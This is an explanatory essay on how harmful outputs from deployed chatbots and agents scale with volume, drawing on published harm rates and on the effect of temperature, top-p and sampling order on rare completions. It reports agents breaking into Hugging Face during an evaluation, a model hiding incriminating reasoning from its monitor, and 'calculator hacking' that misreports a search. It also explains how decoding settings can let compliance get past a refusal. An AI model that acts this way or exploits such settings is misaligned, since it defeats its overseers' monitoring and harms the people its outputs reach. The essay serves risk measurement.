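If the queries arrive independently, each of the three services produces an average of 2.5 harmful outputs a day and has a 92% chance of producing at least one. Counting harmful outputs would therefore not distinguish the services, but they differ greatly for someone who wants a harmful output and is willing to keep asking.

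For a fixed list of queries, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one harmful output, which they call the aggregate risk, as

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n),

where p_i is the elicitation probability of query *i* and the model answers each query once. When all of these probabilities are small, the product is close to e raised to minus their sum, so only the sum matters. The spread matters when some of them are large. Take a thousand queries with an average elicitation probability of one in a thousand. If they all have that probability, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. If one query always gets a harmful reply and the other 999 never do, the chance is 100%.

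Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, but that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high probability. For example, 500,000 queries with a probability of one in 100,000 each give a 99.3% chance of at least one harmful output. In their misuse tests, they had a model write queries designed to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, so the results don't show how risk is spread across ordinary traffic.

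How the risk is spread across queries also determines how the expected count changes when people ask about different things. If every query carries the same tiny risk, a change in topics has no effect. But if all the risk comes from 2,500 queries a day, a news story that makes ten times as many people ask about the same subject raises the expected count from 2.5 to 25 a day, while total traffic barely changes. One person with a script could send another 2,500 such queries in an afternoon and double that day's expected count.

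User growth doesn't reliably predict growth in harmful outputs. ChatGPT's rise from 700 million to 1.2 billion weekly users would increase harmful outputs by the same proportion only if new users sent risky queries at the same rate as existing ones.

### Agents draw many outputs per task

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as opening a web page or editing a file. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. One user request can lead to hundreds of outputs, each with its own chance of being harmful.

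If a task takes s outputs, and each independently has a probability p of being harmful, then

chance of at least one harmful output in the task = 1 − (1 − p)^s.

If an agent generates s outputs per task, and each is independently harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful output per task is 1 − (1 − p)^s. This is close to s × p when s × p is small. With 300 outputs per task, the chance is about one in 3,300 if p is one in a million, and 26% if p is one in a thousand. Retries raise the chance further because an agent that repeats a failed step generates more outputs.

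Outputs within a task are unlikely to be independent, since the model chooses each action after reading its earlier ones. An agent that has started to do something harmful may well continue. If harmful outputs always came in runs of ten, their expected number would stay the same, but only about a tenth as many tasks would contain any. The chance that a task contains at least one harmful output is at most s × p, however correlated the outputs are.

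For agents, the number of user messages is a poor measure of N. Mediasat describes OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that are always on and act without a prompt. They watch a user's email and calendar for changes and browse the web on their own cloud computers. Suppose ten million people each had a dot that produced 300 outputs a day (both numbers are invented). Even if none of the owners typed anything, the dots would produce 3 billion outputs a day, more than the daily number of messages from ChatGPT's consumer users in mid-2025.

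The average harm rate would change too, because an agent also responds to emails and web pages written by other people, some of whom may want it to misbehave.

### Does a large N guarantee harmful outputs?

The bounds on log loss don't show that a popular chatbot produces harmful outputs, even if it answers billions of messages a day. At that volume, a harm rate of one in a billion would be expected to produce some every day, and the bounds allow that rate and even 10^-3. But they also allow a rate of 10^-30, at which harmful outputs would in practice never occur.

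A large N only lowers how high p must be before harmful outputs are expected. An average of one a day requires p to be at least 1/N, or 4 × 10^-10, and one a year requires at least 1.1 × 10^-12. Angell and colleagues' claim that "even rare worst-case behaviors will occur" at billions of queries a day is right for behaviours with rates well above these thresholds and wrong for much rarer ones. Only evidence about p, from tests or real use, can show which side of a threshold a behaviour is on.

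In the StrongREJECT experiment, Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, gave at least one harmful reply to 17.9% of the 313 requests when each was sampled 10,000 times. That is 56 requests, so the model produced at least 56 harmful replies in 3.13 million, a rate of at least about 1.8 × 10^-5. A model with that rate that answered 2.5 billion messages a day would be expected to produce at least one harmful output a day if more than about one message in 45,000 were a request like these.

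This argument is much stronger than one that relies on a bound not ruling out harmful outputs, but it depends on the accuracy of the automated judge that scored all those replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000 would by itself produce about 60 hits. Olmo-3-7B is also a small open model, and many commercial services add filters, so their rates could be far lower.

### From outputs to injuries

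A harmful output may never hurt anyone. The expected number of injuries is N × p × r, where r is the average number of injuries per harmful output. If p is one in a million and r is one in ten thousand, 2,500 harmful outputs a day lead to about 91 injuries a year. Both rates are made up, and r is probably even harder to measure than p, because most of what determines it happens after the conversation ends.

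The value of r varies widely between kinds of harm. Abuse aimed at a distressed user can hurt as soon as the person reads it. Instructions for a poison hurt someone only if the reader wants to use them, gets the ingredients and makes no serious mistakes. An agent's output can do damage without anyone reading it, unless the software requires approval first. OpenAI's dots, for instance, can make purchases through a payment service, but Mediasat reports that the user must confirm every payment.

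The number of injuries also depends on who receives the harmful outputs. If poison instructions appeared at random in one reply in a billion, most would go to people who had asked about something like recipes or homework and would ignore them. At the same average rate, they could cause many more injuries if they appeared mainly in replies to dangerous requests, because most would then go to people who had asked for them.

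Any count also depends on which outputs it includes. Broadwater counts a reply as a failure unless the judge labels it both safe and coherent, so gibberish and dangerous instructions both count. That makes sense for a study of reliability, but 2,500 such failures a day could all be gibberish. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* reports high-risk errors separately from overall accuracy, which is more useful for judging danger.

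Different kinds of harm need separate counts because a difference in severity can outweigh a huge difference in frequency. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a model that insults a user once in every million messages produces 912,500 insults a year. If it also gives out information that enables a catastrophe once in every trillion messages, it does so about 0.9 times a year. The two contribute equally to total expected harm if one catastrophic output is a million times as bad as one insult, and many people would say it is far worse than that.

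The expected count is the useful number for the insults, but for the catastrophe it is the chance of at least one, because a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough, as Jones and colleagues point out. At a rate of one in a trillion, the chance of at least one in a year is 60% if the outputs are independent, and lower if they come in clusters.

Some harmful outputs also give people only information they could easily have found elsewhere. One of the target outputs in Jones and colleagues' misuse tests is a sentence that names two household products that produce chlorine gas when mixed. Bleach labels already warn against mixtures of this kind, so the sentence adds little. If nine out of ten people who received a harmful output would have found the same information with a quick search, then only 250 of the 2,500 outputs a day changed what someone knew. This reduction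 doesn't apply to harms that don't come from information, such as a chatbot abusing a user or an agent deleting files by mistake.

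## What harm rates have developers reported from real use?

In a sample of ChatGPT conversations from March 2026, about 3.7 of every 100,000 replies gave unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would mean about 92,500 such replies a day.

That figure is an average harm rate measured on real traffic. Most of the other numbers OpenAI has published measure something else, such as how often a dangerous topic comes up, how often a model fails a deliberately hard test, or how one model compares with another. OpenAI's rates may not hold for Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, which have different users and rules.

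### Failures per 100,000 replies

The March figure comes from a group of OpenAI researchers, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, check the last reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some of the results are below, multiplied out to 2.5 billion messages a day:

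| What the grader looked for | Rate per 100,000 replies | Approximate number in the sample | Expected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information presented as true although the model's reasoning indicated otherwise | 322.3 | 2,256 | 8.1 million |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 | 771 | 2.8 million |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 444 | 1.6 million |
| Hate | 39.0 | 273 | 975,000 |
| Help with violent harm or related crime | 15.9 | 111 | 397,500 |
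| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 86 | 307,500 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 36 | 130,000 |
| Unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 26 | 92,500 |

A service of this size would expect one harmful output a day at a rate of 4 × 10^-10. Even the lowest reported rate is more than 90,000 times that rate.

The self-harm rate is based on only about 26 replies. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, or roughly 60,000 to 136,000 replies a day. The graders could also make mistakes. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, and a few wrong flags per 100,000 replies would change the lowest rates a lot.

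The sample also leaves out much of ChatGPT use. It covers only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. Someone with a dangerous request might well prefer a temporary chat, so the rate across all of ChatGPT could be higher. The daily figures in the table assume that the sample's rate applies to all of ChatGPT.

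The rates also change over time. Hateful replies rose from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2, and rose again to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. For many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

None of the 20 categories covers only the worst outcomes. Instructions for a biological weapon would presumably count as help with violent harm, along with much less serious replies, so the 15.9 figure can't be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

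### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues measured these rates to check a forecasting method they call deployment simulation. They took conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model.

For violent wrongdoing, the forecast matched the measured rate of 15.9 per 100,000. For self-harm, the forecast was 5.5 and the measured rate was 3.7. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, which better engineering could probably reduce.

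Assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better on 8. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, and developers also most need a forecast in that case.

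The researchers also searched the real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour not listed in advance, and found none. They calculated that the search could reliably detect a new kind only if it occurred in at least 2.86 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes the search catches any kind that appears ten times or more in the sample. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a new kind of misbehaviour could occur about 70,000 times a day and still fall below that threshold.

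OpenAI used the same approach for its next model, GPT-5.5. According to the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI estimated rates of disallowed content by having GPT-5.5 rewrite the last replies in GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI made these predictions before release and warns that user traffic changes over time.

System cards also report much higher failure rates from tests on difficult conversations. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 1.3% of the challenging self-harm prompts, about 350 times its rate in real use. OpenAI picks these prompts because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on its challenging prompts don't represent average traffic. Multiplying such a rate by 2.5 billion therefore wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of unsafe replies in real use.

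### How often the topic comes up

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These percentages are based on what users wrote. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the 0.15% by about 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people a week. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the same percentage to 900 million users and got 1.35 million. Both figures estimate how many people in distress turn to ChatGPT, and all of them might have received good replies.

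To get a harm rate, we have to multiply the share of messages on a topic by the share of replies on that topic that are bad:

p (for this topic) = share of messages on the topic × share of those messages that get a bad reply

OpenAI's post gives only the first factor. For the second, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that didn't fully meet OpenAI's standard by 65%, but doesn't give the rate before or after. That could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%, and the second would leave a hundredth as many bad replies.

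The first factor is uncertain too. OpenAI says these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

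### From users to inadequate replies

With a few assumptions, we can still estimate the number of inadequate replies:

| Step | Factor | Running total | Status of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weekly users | 800 million | 800 million people | Reported |
| 2. Share showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million people a week | Estimated by OpenAI from real conversations |
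| 3. Messages with suicidal signs per person per week | 7.3 | 8.75 million messages a week | Partly assumed |
| 4. Share of those messages that get an inadequate reply | 1% | 87,500 replies a week | Assumed |

That comes to 12,500 inadequate replies a day, or an average harm rate of 5 × 10^-6.

The 7.3 in step 3 is 0.05% of a week's 17.5 billion messages, divided by the 1.2 million people. This assumes that those people sent all the messages in that 0.05%, which is unlikely because the definition used for messages is broader. The assumption doesn't affect the result, because the number of people cancels out, leaving 0.05% of 2.5 billion messages a day, times the assumed 1%.

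The failure rate in step 4 matters much more. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports a rate that matches the 1%. OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. In OpenAI's 2025 test on more than a thousand difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the standard 91% of the time. A 9% failure rate would raise the estimate to 112,500 a day. Neither test used a representative sample of real conversations, so the true failure rate could be below 1% or above 9%.

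The measurements by Williams and colleagues allow a rough check. If 0.05% of messages show suicidal signs and 0.0037% of all replies give unsafe assistance with self-harm, there are about 7 unsafe replies for every 100 such messages. The failure rate would be 7% if every unsafe reply went to someone showing those signs. But some probably went to people who asked about methods for a story or out of curiosity, and the two figures come from different models, five months apart.

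A reply could also be "inadequate" by OpenAI's standard without endangering anyone. The mental health clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a different panel might well have produced a different count.

### Unwanted actions by agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. IT Brief UK reports that over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

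If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories. With no top-level alerts, the 3/m rule would put the rate of behaviour that severe below about 1.5 × 10^-7 per trajectory, provided the trajectories are independent and the monitor misses nothing. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, which is some evidence that it works, although employees only report incidents they notice. A trajectory can include hundreds of actions, so these rates can't be compared directly with rates per chatbot reply.

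OpenAI reported this clean record in March 2026, and it applies only to the models and settings that produced it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives that incident as a reason not to rely on isolated test environments alone, and says it now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings.

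For newer models, OpenAI has replayed agent tasks in the same way as chatbot conversations. This is harder because an agent's actions change files and other systems, and letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using the original records and a copy of the code. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

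OpenAI's headline results from these replays are mostly comparisons:

- The blogger TheZvi, in *GPT 5.5*, reads OpenAI's chart for that model as showing more misaligned actions than GPT-5.4.
- For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported actions that the user had not asked for, "though absolute rates remain low".
- For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as with Sol.

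Halving the flags is a real improvement if the monitor catches problems equally well in both models. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the drop could come from missed cases. A test of this size could also miss very rare actions. If an agent did something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no examples in 54,000 tasks.

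### Counts without a rate

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about one referral per billion messages. Referrals don't measure harmful outputs, though, because each concerns a user who worried OpenAI, and ChatGPT may have refused everything that user asked for.

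Reported deaths don't show how often ChatGPT gives harmful replies either. Digital Trends cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. These links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. Even a complete list would not show how many harmful replies ChatGPT gives for each death.

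OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The first report will cover the second half of 2026 and include data on how OpenAI detects and responds to possible violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. It could add more counts of dangerous users without giving a figure for how often ChatGPT helped them.

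## What do temperature and top-p do to a rare completion?

The rates OpenAI measured hold only for the decoding settings ChatGPT used at the time. The same model can have a very different harm rate at another temperature or under another rule for discarding unlikely tokens. Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely. Top-p sampling makes many rare completions impossible and the rest somewhat more likely. When an operator uses both, the outcome can depend on which the software applies first.

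### One rare token

Because exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, dividing every logit by T is the same as raising each token's original probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total:

probability of token *i* at temperature T = p_i^(1/T) / [p_1^(1/T) + … + p_V^(1/T)]

Here p_i is the token's probability at T = 1.

Suppose a model receives a dangerous request and can open its reply with only two tokens. "Sorry" has a probability of 0.999 and leads to a refusal, while "Sure" has a probability of 0.001 and leads to a harmful reply. At T = 1.5 the exponent is 2/3, which turns 0.001 into 0.01 and leaves 0.999 almost unchanged. Dividing by their sum gives "Sure" a probability of about 0.0099, roughly ten times the original. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the probability of "Sure" drops to about one in a million.

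Temperature has a larger effect on rarer tokens. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 multiplies a probability of one in a thousand by ten, but it multiplies one in a billion by a thousand. If each of 2.5 billion daily messages depended on a single one-in-a-billion choice, the expected number of harmful outputs would be 2.5 a day at T = 1, 2,500 a day at T = 1.5, and about one every eight years at T = 0.7.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that most default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0. Meta's settings file for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses 0.6, the popular open-source program llama.cpp uses 0.8, and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs use 1.0. In the two-token example, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 would cut the probability of "Sure" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

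A lower temperature reduces harm only when the harmful token is the less likely one. If "Sure" started at 0.6 and "Sorry" at 0.4, T = 0.5 would raise "Sure" to 0.69.

### A hundred thousand rare tokens

The two-token example leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.999 and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.001, so that each has a probability of 10^-8. At T = 1.5, each unsuitable token's value becomes about 4.6 × 10^-6 before dividing by the total. Together these values add up to 0.46, compared with 0.999 for the sensible token, so the combined probability of the unsuitable tokens rises from 0.1% to 32%.

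| Temperature | Probability of one token that had 0.001 at T = 1 | Combined probability of 100,000 tokens that shared 0.001 at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 10^-9 % |
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 0.00004% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 32% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 91% |

If *n* tokens share a probability *q* equally, their combined weight before normalization is n^(1−1/T) × q^(1/T). The factor n^(1−1/T) is about 46 for 100,000 tokens at T = 1.5, which is why a long tail of tokens gains so much more than a single rare token.

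Most tokens in such a tail make no sense at that point in the sentence, so a high temperature mainly produces gibberish. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, without discarding any tokens. Six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 because their text became incoherent. The share of their replies that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of finished but wrong answers did not rise.

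The other seven models lost at most 10 points, so the temperature at which text collapses depends on the model. It also depends on how developers train the model after its initial training on text. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points and Llama lost 38.

Collapse also limits how much coherent harm a high temperature can produce. A readable harmful reply needs the unlikely opening "Sure" and then a long run of text without a stray token. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.001 and each of the next 100 steps has one sensible token at 0.999 and the same tail of 100,000 tokens. The probability of the complete harmful reply is then:

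| Temperature | Probability of "Sure" | Chance of 100 steps without a stray token | Probability of the whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 90% | 0.0009 |
| 1.07 | 0.0016 | 72% | 0.0011 |
| 1.2 | 0.0032 | 12% | 0.0004 |
| 1.3 | 0.0049 | 0.1% | 0.000006 |
| 1.5 | 0.0099 | 3 × 10^-17 | 3 × 10^-19 |

The peak at about 1.07 depends on the numbers chosen here. Real models usually have several sensible tokens to choose from and can sometimes recover from a stray one. But the trade-off remains, because a higher temperature both helps a model get past its refusal and makes the rest of the reply harder to finish.

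### Whole completions

Raising a completion's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T can give a badly wrong estimate of its probability at temperature T. Take the 50-token passage from earlier, in which each token has a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 and the whole passage has a probability of about 0.005. Suppose a single rival token has the other 0.1 at each step. At T = 0.5, the probability of each token in the passage rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988, and that of the whole passage rises to 0.54. This is about a hundred times its probability at T = 1, whereas squaring 0.005 gives an estimate of only 0.00003.

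The shortcut leaves out the division at each step. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains the correct formula:

probability at temperature T = (probability at T = 1)^(1/T) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

Z_t is the sum of all the tokens' probabilities at step *t*, each raised to the power 1/T. It depends on the text so far, so different completions have different divisors.

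In practice, this means recalculating the probabilities at every position. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models pick when asked to choose one, does this for all 29 of its combinations of decoding settings, using logits stored from a single pass of the model. An evaluator who has already computed the probability of one harmful text could therefore find its probability at other temperatures with little extra computation.

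One can also raise the probability of each whole completion to the power 1/T, then divide once by the sum of these values over all completions. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call the result the power distribution. They built a sampler for it because it improved reasoning without further training, and they call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling draws from the same distribution.

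The two methods can push a harm rate in opposite directions. Suppose a model refuses with a probability of 0.6, using one of four equally likely wordings, and complies with a probability of 0.4, always using the same wording. The probability of each refusal text is 0.15, and that of the harmful text is 0.4. At T = 0.5:

- Ordinary temperature squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.6 and 0.4, to give 0.36 and 0.16. The harmful reply falls from 40% to 31%.
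- The power distribution squares the probability of each whole text. The four refusals come to 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09 and the harmful text to 0.16, so the harmful reply rises to 64%.

A first token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every text that begins with it. Ordinary temperature raises that sum to a power. The power distribution instead raises each text's probability to a power before adding them up, which penalises an answer that the model can word in many ways. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Compared with low temperature, the power distribution favours tokens followed by more predictable text. The difference shrinks as a reply nears its end, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that it disappears at the last token.

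Refusals usually vary less in wording than harmful answers, so the example is probably backwards in giving the refusal more wordings. If the refusal had one wording and the harmful reply had four, the power distribution would cut the harmful share to 10%, compared with 31% under ordinary temperature.

### Discarding the tail

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling. In one example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Plain sampling produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues attributed the nonsense to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each unlikely but together drawn too often.

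Their remedy was to discard that tail at each step and rescale the rest. If the kept tokens have a total probability of K, then

- a kept token's new probability is its old probability divided by K;
- every other token's new probability is zero.

A rare completion can therefore become impossible or more likely. It becomes impossible if top-p removes any one of its tokens. In the detective novel example, the first token of the reply "The butler" has a probability of only 0.002. If a few other first tokens together cover 90% of the probability, top-p at 0.9 removes "The", and the reply can never appear.

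A completion made only of kept tokens becomes more likely at every step where the rule discards something. At top-p 0.9, the kept tokens' total probability K is at least 0.9, so each token's probability rises by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Over 100 tokens, the completion's probability can rise by a factor of at most (1/0.9)^100, or about 38,000. For example, if the kept tokens at every step have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of a 100-token completion made only of the 0.4 tokens rises from about 10^-40 to 10^-35. The actual gain is usually smaller, because the last token added to the set tends to push K above 0.9.

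So top-p moves probability towards rare completions only if they survive the cut. Even then, a 38,000-fold gain for one wording doesn't mean that harmful replies as a class become 38,000 times more likely, because much of the gain may come from other wordings of the same harmful answer that the cut has removed. The total probability for the class depends on how the cut affects the few choices that decide whether the model refuses or complies, and whether the text derails later.

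The effect on the average harm rate depends on how these choices look across queries. Suppose a service with 2.5 billion messages a day receives three kinds of dangerous query, that the first token decides whether the reply is harmful, and that every compliant reply is harmful:

| Probabilities at the first token | Queries per day | Harmful outputs per day, plain sampling | With top-p 0.9 | With greedy decoding |
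|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 99%, comply 1% | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse 65%, comply 30%, other 5% | 25,000 | 7,500 | 7,895 | 0 |
| Comply 60%, refuse 40% | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Total | 277,500 | 11,500 | 9,395 | 2,500 |

Top-p removes all the harm from queries the model nearly always refuses and slightly increases the harm from queries it already often complies with. With these invented numbers, the total harm falls, but it would rise if the 99% queries were absent.

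*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) proved that truncation, which discards tokens below a probability threshold, can guarantee with a suitable threshold that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in real language. This helps explain why truncation keeps text readable. The guarantee offers no protection against harmful text, because people write plenty of that too.

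Other truncation rules have the same two effects but set the cutoff differently. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, regardless of how the probability is spread. If "Sure" ranks second with a probability of 0.001, top-k with k = 40 keeps it and barely changes its probability, whereas top-p at 0.9 removes it. Top-k also has no fixed limit on how much a token's probability can increase. When the model has hundreds of reasonable options and the top 40 hold only 20% of the probability, each of those 40 becomes five times as likely. Holtzman and colleagues warned that this rescaling can make unsuitable tokens more likely if they are among those kept.

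Min-p, as *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) defines it, keeps a token if its probability is at least a base value times the probability of the most likely token. With a base value of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.097 when a confident model gives its top token a probability of 0.97, and it falls to 0.03 when a less certain model gives its top token 0.3.

### Which comes first

If the software applies temperature before top-p or min-p, temperature changes the probabilities these filters use to decide which tokens to keep. A token that they would remove at T = 1 can then remain at a higher temperature.

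Suppose the first token of a reply is a refusal with probability 0.97, compliance with probability 0.02, and something else with probability 0.01. At T = 1, top-p at 0.95 keeps only the refusal, because its probability already exceeds 0.95. At T = 1.5, the three probabilities become 0.891, 0.067 and 0.042. The refusal now falls short of 0.95, so top-p also keeps compliance. Dividing by their combined probability of 0.958 gives compliance a 7% chance of being sampled.

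| Decoding settings | Refusal | Compliance | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1.5, no truncation | 89.1% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| T = 1.5, then top-p 0.95 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.95, then T = 1.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1.5, then min-p 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1.5, then min-p 0.05 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| T = 1.5 and top-k 2, in either order | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

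A service that received 25,000 queries like this a day would produce about 1,750 harmful outputs a day if it applied temperature before top-p, and none if it applied top-p first. With temperature first, compliance stays at zero until T reaches about 1.15, then jumps to about 3%. An evaluator who found no harmful outputs at T = 1.1 would therefore have no warning that they appear at T = 1.2.

At temperatures below 1, the order has the opposite effect. If refusal has a probability of 0.94 and compliance 0.06, applying top-p 0.95 first keeps both, and T = 0.7 then reduces compliance to 1.9%. Applying temperature first raises refusal to 98.1%, which exceeds 0.95 on its own, so top-p removes compliance entirely. Applying temperature first therefore makes the top-p cut stricter at temperatures below 1 and looser above 1.

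Among popular programs for running models, Hugging Face's software, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncation by default, while llama.cpp truncates first, according to Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. Moving a model from one program to another could therefore change its harm rate, even if the operator keeps the same model and the same numbers in its settings.

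The change may not noticeably affect the model's ordinary performance. On the seven models in La Rosa's main comparison, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at T = 0.7 and T = 1. Exam scores depend mostly on likely tokens, and the order matters most for unlikely ones.

Roush and colleagues also counted how many tokens each rule keeps when temperature comes first. The counts below are the median per step across ten open models:

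| Rule | Tokens kept at T = 1 | Tokens kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-k 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Top-nσ 1 | 1 | 1 |

Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within *n* standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature shrinks the distances between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the set never changes. Top-k is also immune, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens. (The count of 51 for a rule that should keep 50 is as Roush and colleagues report it.)

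When top-p lets in most of the vocabulary, it no longer filters out the unreliable, low-probability tokens that Holtzman and colleagues designed it to remove. At T = 2, coding agents running Qwen3.5-9B with top-p fixed none of 100 software bugs, because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. With top-nσ, the same model fixed 51.

A truncation rule that keeps text coherent at T = 2 can also keep harmful replies readable, because it removes the junk tokens that would turn them into gibberish. Suppose truncation leaves only two tokens, a refusal token at 0.85 and a compliance token at 0.10. At T = 1, compliance has a probability of 10.5% after rescaling. If the software then applies T = 2 to those two tokens, compliance rises to 26%, and at still higher temperatures it approaches 50%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals do become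 less reliable in real models under such settings at T = 2.

### Greedy decoding

As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. Top-k with k = 1 is also greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, each query has an elicitation probability of either 0 or 1, and the average harm rate is the share of queries whose greedy reply is harmful.

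In the table of dangerous queries above, greedy decoding produces the fewest harmful outputs, 2,500 a day. They all come from the one kind of query that the model is more likely than not to comply with, and under greedy decoding such a query gets a harmful reply every time. Under plain sampling, 40% of those attempts would fail. If such queries were more than ten times as common, greedy decoding would produce more harmful outputs than plain sampling.

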